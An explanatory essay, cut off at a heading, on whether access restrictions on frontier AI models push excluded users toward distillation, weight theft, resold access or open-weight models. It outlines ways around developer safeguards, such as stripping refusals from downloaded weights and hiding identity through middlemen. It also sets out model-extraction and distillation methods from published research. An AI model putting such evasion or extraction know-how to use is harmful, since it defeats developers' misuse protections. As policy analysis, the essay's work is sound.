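# Do access restrictions on frontier AI models drive distillation and theft?

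## Who is shut out of frontier models, and what they can do instead

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, that is among the most capable available. Most of the strongest are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and offers it to others as a service, which it can refuse to provide. Since 2025 American developers, and lately the US government, have refused access more often and more selectively. They have excluded entire countries, firms because of who owns them, and people who have not passed a vetting procedure. Here, "access denial" means any such refusal, and an "excluded actor" is anyone a restriction keeps from using a model lawfully.

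A model that can find security holes in software or help with dangerous biology seems safer in fewer hands, but people who cannot get something one way often get it, or something like it, another way. People denied access to a model might train their own on its answers, steal it, buy access through a middleman, or download a free model with weaker protections. This move to another source of similar capability is called displacement, and the safety value of denying access depends heavily on how much displacement happens.

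### Using a model and holding it

The most familiar way to reach a closed model is an app, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), a connection through which their own software sends text to the model and gets text back. They pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Cloud companies offer the same connection to their customers. In *Project Glasswing*, for instance, Anthropic priced its Claude Mythos Preview model at $25 per million tokens sent in and $125 per million sent back, through its own API or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. None of these customers receives the weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that makes up the model.

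Someone who holds the weights, by contrast, can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer does not see the questions, and can train it further, for example to stop it refusing. Developers guard against harmful use with refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. Only refusal training is part of the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's side of the connection, so they don't apply to someone who has the file, and the developer cannot take the file back.

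Access can also be partial. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort outside evaluators' access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and see answers. Grey-box access adds partial access to the model's internals, such as seeing the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token or training it further on chosen data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. Deeper access allows better testing but also gives a thief more to take, which is partly why developers limit it.

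### The kinds of restriction

OpenAI was already holding back a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with partners. It said it wanted to give people time to assess the model's properties. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restrictions of 2026 as more a consolidation of that practice than a break with it. That seems fair for the phased previews, but restrictions by country and by ownership are different because a firm cannot get access by waiting.

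Regional blocks are the bluntest access restrictions. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services by September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either, though RTÉ reported that some users there reached American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

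Companies could also get around regional restrictions by using a subsidiary in a permitted country. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would refuse to serve any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that governments could compel such organisations to share data or help intelligence services, and that the organisations could use its models to advance their own AI development, including by distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described this as the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers by foreign ownership, one that could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

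A developer can also cut off a single competitor by closing its accounts. One effect of the September 2025 rule is to cut off a whole class of rivals, because it applies to a Chinese AI laboratory with a Singapore office just as it does to a Chinese bank.

In the spring of 2026 the restrictions began to reach American and allied users as well. On 7 April Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview generally and gave it to a small set of partners, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders patch first. Access went to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft,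 JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, so even the expanded programme covered only a tiny share of them.

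Trusted-access programmes are more permanent. They are a form of tiered access, in which a developer offers users different models or levels of safeguard depending on who they are. OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 version of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 7 May 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a user who asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. The default model declines and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the model writes the demonstration. SecurityBrief UK reported that individuals with the most cyber-focused models must switch on extra account security, and that OpenAI still blocks requests that could support real-world harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* described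 a still more permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went to a smaller group of approved partners.

Anthropic adopted a similar structure in June, selling one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of those sessions were harmless. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By the November release, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Someone who doesn't qualify loses only a few sensitive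 functions, a much milder exclusion than a regional block.

Governments have started to make these decisions too. An executive order of early June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government previews the most capable models before any other trusted partner does. The threshold for which models count is classified. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI contrasts the preview scheme with the European Union's rules, under which the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models come from a published statute. Firms and allied governments can at least read the European rules and plan around them.

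The latest restriction applies to everybody. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining the next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and notes that all existing Claude models stay on sale. Because current customers keep their access, the pause gives them less reason to look for alternatives than a cut-off would.

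In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht expects access to narrow further for reasons beyond misuse: developers fear distillation and theft, the US government may find control over access useful in bargaining, and every extra user takes up scarce computing power. This scarcity makes it harder to say who is shut out, because a start-up that cannot afford enough tokens is at a disadvantage even if no one has denied it access.

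### Who is left outside

Excluded actors have little in common apart from the exclusion, and a restriction that stops one may hardly trouble another.

Rival model developers want training material in bulk. Leicht cites reports that the "fast followers", companies such as China's DeepSeek that trail the frontier by six to nine months, owe part of their success to distillation, which requires more or less unfettered use of an API. Even if excluded firms are later found to be copying models, that doesn't show that exclusion caused the copying, because developers may have excluded them on suspicion of copying. Anthropic gave the risk of distillation as a reason for its 2025 ownership rule.

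Ordinary users and businesses in blocked countries mostly want a good assistant. They have no use for millions of recorded answers and no means of stealing weights. They can get an assistant through a connection that hides their location, or use a capable domestic model instead. RTÉ linked the absence of American products from China to the growth of home-grown models from Alibaba and Baidu.

Criminals are shut out in every country because developers forbid criminal use. Many could open an account in a permitted country and lie about their purpose, so the obstacles they face are refusals, monitoring and identity checks. A fraudster or extortionist may only need a model that does one job without refusing, even if it is well short of the frontier.

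States have money, patience and intelligence services, and some want the models for espionage or military use. Blocking access from their territory does not reliably keep them out. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, with custom software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

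Restrictions also shut out independent evaluators, security researchers, start-ups and allied governments, though almost nobody meant to exclude them. Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups in San Francisco and officials in allied capitals looking for their names in the first Glasswing announcement and finding a short list of American corporations. Evaluators had trouble even before Glasswing. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 British government paper which found that commercial secrecy, security worries and a lack of established practice make it hard for them to get the information they need. This group is the least likely to steal anything. RUSI expects some countries to rely more on models they can download, or to build their own, and points to a planned "fully sovereign" British model and to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Not all of these projects are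 reactions to being denied access, since Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, another of RUSI's examples, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing.

### What an excluded actor can do

Five responses are open to someone who cannot lawfully use the model they want.

- Distil it. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do this routinely with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes unauthorised distillation when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities without ever containing the teacher's weights.

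- Extract or steal it. Parameter extraction is computing some of a model's internal numbers from its answers to queries. Weight theft is copying the whole file, by breaking into a computer system or with the help of an insider, and it yields the model itself.

- Buy resold access. A middleman with working accounts passes the excluded user's queries to the real model and hides where they come from; the trade calls such a service a transfer station.

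- Use open weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This can be entirely lawful. The user accepts whatever gap separates the best open model from the closed one, and can remove its refusals.

- Go without. The actor does the work by other means, drops it, or waits for the developer to widen access.

Distillation, parameter extraction and resale depend on someone getting answers from the live service. Tighter access rules can therefore both raise the demand for copying and reduce the supply of material to copy, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, a distilled model's abilities depend in part on how many of the original model's outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power is available to train on them.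 Stealing weights or using an open-weight model requires no access to the service, so account rules do little to prevent either.

The responses also differ in which safeguards remain. A resold query still passes through the developer's filters, although the developer no longer knows who is asking. A stolen or downloaded model comes without filters or monitoring. The Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while picking up little or nothing from the teacher's safety training. This claim needs testing, because the Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation and its brief gives no measurements to support it.

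### The question in testable form

A usable test of access restrictions compares the same actor's situation when the developer denies access and when it grants supervised access. Under supervised access, the actor uses the model lawfully, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, through an account the developer can close. The general public has roughly this kind of access to Fable 5, and Trusted Access for Cyber is a version for specialists. Asking only whether restrictions "work" is too vague, because every restriction hinders some people and fails to stop others. Unrestricted access is the wrong baseline because no leading developer offers its most capable closed models on those terms.

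Two outcomes then need to be measured separately. The first is capability, meaning what the actor can do after being denied access, and how soon. Timing matters because an advantage is not expected to last. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. In the November essay, excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Denying access for half a year may still help a lot if defenders spend the time patching. The second outcome is supervision, meaning whether the model the actor ends up with still refuses harmful requests, and whether anyone monitors its use.

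Denying an actor access to a frontier model can reduce the capability they get but also weaken the safeguards on it. For example, a criminal who gives up on a frontier model and downloads a weaker open one loses capability but escapes monitoring. For each kind of evidence, the question is therefore whether denial changes how much capability an actor gets and how well safeguarded it is, compared with giving the same actor supervised access.

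## What reasoning about incentives predicts

Denying access to a model can increase demand for copies of it, but can also reduce the supply of outputs to train copies on. Some writers base their arguments on the first effect and others on the second. They disagree about how large each effect is and which excluded actors it applies to.

### The case that denial drives people elsewhere

When a popular product is blocked, some customers will still pay to get it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that customers in mainland China, including professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, pay middlemen for access to American models. These payments fund the false identities, foreign phone numbers and payment channels that a company seeking to distill a model would otherwise have to arrange itself. Middlemen can also sell records of their customers' questions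 and the models' answers to Chinese model makers. Uren calls these records a "happy by-product" of a trade that would exist without them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, similarly describes a market that extends far beyond the few laboratories American companies have accused.

On this view, a block meant to stop a few laboratories creates many paying customers for middlemen, and their payments fund the laboratories' access. Uren expects the middlemen to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. The US government's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone, probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of them, but only because nobody could use them.

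RUSI makes a different argument, about customers who still have access. The June order showed allied governments and firms that they could lose a frontier model overnight. A bank or ministry that relies on such a model risks losing it, so it may sensibly pay for a worse model that nobody can take away. The threat alone is enough to have this effect, so a restriction aimed at one country can worry customers in many others. RUSI points to the European Commission's new Technological Sovereignty Package, and to Huawei, which markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. If those customers move to Chinese open-weight models, the American developer loses revenue from them and the ability to supervise them.

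Both arguments probably overstate how much of this behaviour comes from being denied access. Uren reports that Chinese buyers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price for resold access. These buyers are avoiding the price as well as the block, so lawful sales at full price would shrink the resale market but not end it. Open-weight models also attract people who can buy access to Claude or GPT, so regional blocks don't explain all of their appeal. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products, and that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

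### The case that access feeds the copiers

The opposing argument begins with the cost of building a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. The companies have to earn this back from subscriptions and API fees. A rival that skips part of the work by training on their outputs can charge less, or give its model away. Leicht thinks no developer can sustain this for long if it has only about six months to recover its investment before someone distils the result. He forecasts tighter access partly for this reason, but he doesn't recommend it because he thinks restrictions would hurt start-ups and slow innovation.

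*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the national-security version of the case. American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and distillation bypasses that protection. A copier can target particular skills, such as software engineering, by choosing which questions to ask. The American model generates the data, which frees China's limited supply of advanced chips for other uses. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill, others can distil it from that developer's model.

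CNAS would respond by making every stage harder. It wants American companies to share signs of suspicious use, and the government to act against the middlemen. It also wants the president to bar American companies from serving named foreign actors, which would deny access by government order, though much more narrowly than blocking a whole country.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), emphasises punishment. It argues that the firms American developers accused of distillation presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, but went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of what they got. On this view, detecting them without penalising them changes little. Wildeford and Bearman make the same point in nearly the same words, but Bearman works at IAPS, so the two pieces amount to one argument.

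A rough calculation supports the claim that distillation is cheap. CNAS cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even at $125 per million tokens, the price Anthropic later set for Mythos Preview output, 400 billion tokens would cost $50 million. That is less than 0.3% of the $18 billion, although the comparison is loose because the $18 billion covered far more than training data.

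But the low price of the data also weakens part of the case for restrictions. If the data costs so little, a restriction that only doubles or triples the price won't deter a determined company. An effective restriction has to limit how much data the company can collect or expose the company to serious penalties. The low price also weakens CNAS's inference that the campaigns must be worthwhile because they would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error". A company will buy something cheap for a small benefit, so its spending shows only that it expects to gain more than it pays.

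The size of that gain is in dispute. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, judged that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. An article in Just Security says that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. It predicts that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million to MiniMax, although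 DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. If distillation matters little, denying access can have little effect by either preventing or provoking it.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Toner warned that measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate use and get in the way of ordinary customers. Those customers then have more reason to look for alternatives. Companies that focus on preventing distillation may also neglect the threat from hackers and disloyal employees. If CNAS is right that one developer's gains spread to others, a restriction that stops nine out of ten copiers may achieve much less than 90% of its purpose.

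### Users want answers, rival developers want training data

Considering users and developers separately resolves much of the disagreement. A student in Shanghai who needs help with a program wants answers, which lawful access would provide, so denying access creates unmet demand that a middleman can serve. The first case describes this student fairly well.

A rival developer wants outputs it can train on, and lawful access would not include permission to use them that way. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid paying customers to use its services to train competing models, to resell the services without approval, or to help anyone else do either. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 also bars business customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with a defined exception. If Anthropic started selling in China, the Beijing developer Moonshot could buy Claude for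 its accountants, but it still could not lawfully train its Kimi models on Claude's answers and would have the same reason to want them as before.

Developers that have not been denied access also distil other companies' models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that his American company xAI had at least partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said AI companies generally distil one another. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* judges it very likely that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Developers also use foreign models as teachers when the law allows it. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start one stage of its Inkling model's training. These developers all had a stronger or more convenient teacher available, and being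 shut out of a market had little to do with their choice.

Denial does make distillation harder and legally riskier for a developer. An excluded company has to hide its location and identity, and replace accounts as the provider closes them. As Sokhansanj explains, breaking a website's terms of service is not generally a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but using false accounts or borrowed credentials to get around a cut-off might be. A paying customer who distils breaches a contract, whereas an excluded company that distils through a fake account may be committing fraud. This risk should matter much more to a company such as Alibaba, which has a New York stock listing and operations in the United States, than to one with no American business.

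In another respect, denial reduces the risk, because an excluded company has less to lose. Anthropic's terms require a lawful customer to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service, and they let Anthropic suspend it for a suspected breach and take it to arbitration. Suspension would disrupt a company that depends on Claude for its daily work, while one that has only ever used Claude through a middleman would lose an account that the middleman can replace. Incentives alone don't settle which effect is stronger, though if IAPS is right that the expected cost is trivial, neither has deterred anyone much so far.

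The best argument that denial drives distillation is therefore that excluded users pay for a resale network, which makes data easier for developers to get. Denial hardly affects how much developers want the data. CNAS and Uren agree that demand from ordinary customers sustains the infrastructure that distillers exploit, and that these customers' everyday questions hide the distillers' traffic. It might make sense for American companies to serve ordinary users in China and refuse only AI developers. That would take customers away from the resellers without giving anyone the right to train on the answers.

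However, opening the market would replace one source of cover and data with another, and nobody knows which would be larger. Developers could pose as ordinary businesses, and lawful Chinese apps built on Claude would collect records of questions and answers just as middlemen do. Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of the outputs but forbid them to help a rival train on those outputs, a ban that would be hard to enforce in China.

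Criminals want answers, as other users do, but ones that a model's developer refuses to give anyone. Lawful access therefore does not satisfy them, just as it does not satisfy other developers. This matters a great deal when estimating whether denying access backfires.

### What the economic models cover

Economists and computer scientists have modelled parts of this problem. *The Distillation Game* (2026), which deals most directly with copying, treats it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The developer moves first and chooses which answers to release. These may differ from the model's normal answers only within a limit, ε, because customers still need them to be useful. The copier then trains a student model that may differ from the released answers by up to a second limit, ρ, and favours the answers most valuable to it.

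The value of the game, V(ε, ρ), is the average benefit the copier can still obtain after the developer has made its best choice. If the developer changes nothing (ε = 0), the copier keeps the full benefit. Allowing larger changes can only reduce that benefit, but customers also get the altered answers. The value depends on how far each side can move and has no term for who is asking. The game therefore describes an alternative to denying access and cannot predict how excluded customers would respond.

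*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models two developers competing over two periods. If the first developer makes its model too open in the first period, it loses in the second. A developer that expects to lose anyway does best by making its model as open as possible and taking its profit early, a strategy the paper calls "Harvest". One that intends to stay ahead chooses the greatest openness at which it can still win. Openness in this sense is not the same as API access, but by the same logic a leader would restrict what rivals could learn from, and a developer that expects to lose would not. Developers would then have a commercial reason to restrict access even if no one ever misused a model, so those that cite safety may also have this motive.

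In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the developer of a general model decides how openly to offer it to a specialist firm that will adapt it. Openness runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything is public and unrestricted). More openness reduces the developer's direct revenue but brings indirect benefits such as reputation. If the developer releases nothing, the specialist gets zero. This simplification is reasonable for a paper about regulation, but it rules out displacement because the excluded firm has no other option.

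*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* draws more on data, estimating a model in which developers choose how open to be and downstream firms then respond. According to its introduction, little empirical research has explored the trade-off between the short-run costs and long-run payoffs of openness.

The policy choice is an old one in the economics of innovation. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes it as a dilemma between tolerating free-riding, which encourages competition, and suppressing it, which protects the profits that pay for investment. *Old Moats for New Models* gives some reason to doubt Leicht's claim that developers cannot live with copying. It distinguishes a firm's control over the knowledge in its product from its control over complementary assets, the specialised infrastructure and capabilities a competitor would also need. It predicts that tight control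 of those assets will keep the market concentrated. A leading developer may therefore still do well when rivals copy from its models' answers, if it has more computing power than they do.

No published model seems to include both excluded customers, who can buy resold access or download a substitute, and rivals who learn from the resale. Simple arithmetic can at least show which assumptions the answer depends on.

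### An illustrative calculation

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a frontier model, and each would cause one unit of harm with its full help. Under supervised access, safeguards stop 90% of them, so the other 100 cause 100 units of harm.

Suppose the developer denies all 1,000 access. One in ten buys resold access, where the same safeguards apply, so 10 of these 100 people succeed and cause 10 units of harm. A share *s* of the 1,000 ends up using an open-weight model, including anyone who tried resale first and was refused. The open model has 60% of the frontier model's capability, and its safeguards stop only 10% of misusers, so this group causes 1,000 × *s* × 0.9 × 0.6 = 540*s* units. Total harm under denial is 10 + 540*s*, which exceeds the 100 units under access if more than one sixth of the misusers (about 17%) switch to open models.

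That result assumes that the 900 people whom safeguards stop under supervised access give up, and many would not. Somebody who is refused help with writing malicious software can download an open model just as easily as somebody who never had an account. If the refused users switch at the same rate *s*, they add 900 × *s* × 0.9 × 0.6, or 486*s*. The total for supervised access is then 100 + 486*s*, which is more than denial's 10 + 540*s* for every possible value of *s*, so denial never backfires in this case.

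This conclusion doesn't depend on the 60% figure and holds for any open model that is no better than the frontier one. The frontier model's safeguards would have stopped nine in ten of these people anyway, so denial affects only the other 100. Under denial, 10 of them still get past the safeguards through resale, and the other 90 do no more harm with an open model than they would have done with the frontier one.

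The two versions differ only in what refused users do, and the truth probably lies between them. If *r* is the share of refused users who switch, denial backfires when *s*, the share of denied users who switch, is greater than 1/6 + 0.9*r*. For example, if 20% of refused users switch, denial backfires only if more than about 35% of denied users do.

| Assumption | Harm with supervised access | Harm under denial | Denial backfires if |
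|---|---|---|---|
| Refused users give up | 100 | 10 + 540*s* | *s* > 1/6 |
| Refused users switch at rate *r* | 100 + 486*r* | 10 + 540*s* | *s* > 1/6 + 0.9*r* |
| Refused users switch at rate *s* | 100 + 486*s* | 10 + 540*s* | never |
| As above, and denial raises open models' capability to *c* | 100 + 486*s* | 10 + 900*sc* | *c* > 0.54 + 0.1/*s* |

There is decent reason to expect *s* to be larger than *r*. Someone in a blocked country needs another model for all their work, including harmless work, so they may already be using a weakly guarded one when they decide to misuse it. A refused user in a permitted country still has the frontier model for everything else and has to make an extra effort to find a substitute. The difference is probably small for committed criminals, who will make that effort, but it could be substantial for people who misuse a model on impulse or out of curiosity.

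Denial can also backfire by making open models better, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose half of each group switches. Supervised access then leads to 343 units of harm and denial to 280. Denial would cause more harm only if it raised the open models' capability from 0.60 of the frontier to above 0.74. Denial itself would have to cause this improvement of almost a quarter, on top of any progress open models would have made anyway. If only a quarter of users switch, the required capability is 0.94, nearly equal to the frontier.

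RUSI argues that governments and firms that fear a cut-off put money and talent into open and national models, which might make the models available to excluded users more capable. The resale market could add to this by supplying training data. But restrictions might also make those models less capable. Many of the leading open-weight models come from the Chinese developers that American companies accuse of distillation, and if restrictions keep training data from them, misusers will have a weaker model to download. The harm excluded users can do therefore depends on how much rival developers manage to copy.

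Better open models could weaken the safeguards on closed ones as well. Wildeford and Bearman note that several companies decide whether to release a model based on its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with few safeguards reduces the marginal risk of an American model, so its developer can justify a riskier release.

The arithmetic omits considerations on both sides. It is based on harm being proportional to capability, which is wrong for a task that only the best model can do. If the open model can't do the task, displacement causes no harm and denial clearly helps. The arithmetic also leaves out time, and with it the value of a head start for defenders. Two other omissions are points in favor of supervised access. Monitoring can lead a developer to close accounts or warn potential victims, and honest users lose benefits when access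 is denied.

### Quantities to measure

The calculation shows what evidence would help decide between the two cases:

- how many denied users switch to resold access or open-weight models, and how many refused users do the same. The difference between the two rates matters more than either one alone;
- how well the frontier model's safeguards work, and whether they work equally well on resold queries;
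- how close open-weight models come to the frontier on the harmful tasks people would want them for, and how often they refuse;
- how many answers a developer needs to copy a useful ability, and how many it can collect before the provider stops it;
- how much denial itself raises or lowers the capability of open models.

The last of these is probably the hardest to measure. CNAS says that directly testing distillation's contribution would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even that experiment would not show how much of that data the developer would have collected if it had been allowed to buy access openly.

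## Experiments on how much of a model can be copied from its answers

Whether denying access prevents much copying depends partly on how many answers a copier needs. Researchers have measured this since 2016, and their results vary widely with what they tried to copy. A few thousand queries were enough to duplicate simple classifiers exactly. Training on a thousand worked solutions nearly doubled one language model's score on a mathematics exam. Other models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations learned to sound like ChatGPT but gained no knowledge.

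### Recovering a model's internal numbers

The oldest approach, parameter extraction, aims to compute the numbers that make up a model directly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried it on services from Amazon and BigML that host small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as good and bad credit risks. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they took nothing from anyone else. With 650 to 4,013 queries per model, they built copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested, the quickest in 70 seconds.

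Copying was this cheap because the services returned a confidence value with each answer. For logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where x is the input (a list of d numbers), w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Anyone who sees the confidence can reverse the formula to get w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. Without the confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues could still match several types of model on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

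A large language model has billions of parameters and no formula that anyone can reverse like this. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered one layer of several commercial models. A language model passes its input through many layers, which produce a list of h numbers. It then multiplies that list by a matrix W to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

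scores = W · g(prompt)

Here g stands for all the earlier layers, and h is the model's width. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Every answer is a list of 32,000 scores, and the model computes each one from only 4,096 numbers. Once someone has collected 4,096 independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those, so counting the independent lists gives the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on an open model of width 2,048, the count rose with the number of queries until it reached 2,048, and then stopped.

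"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports an attack on two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, carried out with OpenAI's permission. The researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed, and recovered the whole last layer for under $20, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries for the version with the lowest estimate.

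The width gives a rough idea of a model's size but almost no information about what the model can do. Its knowledge and reasoning come from g, and W only converts the result into tokens. In LLaMA 7B, W holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are nonlinear and cannot be solved for with the same algebra. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Parameter extraction is therefore a poor substitute for access, and a copier who wants the model's abilities has to train another model on its answers.

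### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To distil one, a copier collects prompts and the teacher's answers, then adjusts the student to make the teacher's tokens more probable. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

text loss = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives to that token after seeing everything before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which developers also use to train models on answers written by people.

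A developer who can see the teacher's own probabilities, p, can use a second loss:

probability loss = − Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · log q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The first loss trains the student only on the token the teacher produced, while the second also trains it on the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are useful for copying it. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than its chance of being a carrot, and these ratios contain information about how the classifier generalises. They divided the large network's scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which gives unlikely answers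 more weight. In their test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. When they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data and then corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

A closed model's API normally shows outsiders the chosen tokens and hides most or all of the probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as one difference between authorised and adversarial distillation, since an authorised developer may be able to train on the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, while an outsider often gets only outputs.

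An outsider can reduce this handicap by collecting more answers. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the text loss averaged over many answers is the probability loss. For example, if the teacher begins its answer with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, one answer shows only one of these words, but a hundred answers show "yes" about 70 times and "no" about 30 times. The outsider gets a noisy sample of the information that the insider sees exactly, so a limit on the number of queries hurts the outsider more than the insider.

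Insiders have a clearer advantage in on-policy distillation, where the student writes an answer and the teacher assesses it, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists this among the methods that developers of the year's leading models use. Its usual form requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. OpenAI's API could once supply such probabilities, according to Carlini and colleagues, but the company removed the option. Anyone can still get them from an open-weight teacher. As developers rely more on the method, open models may become more convenient teachers than closed ones, even when the closed ones are available.

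### Style without knowledge in 2023

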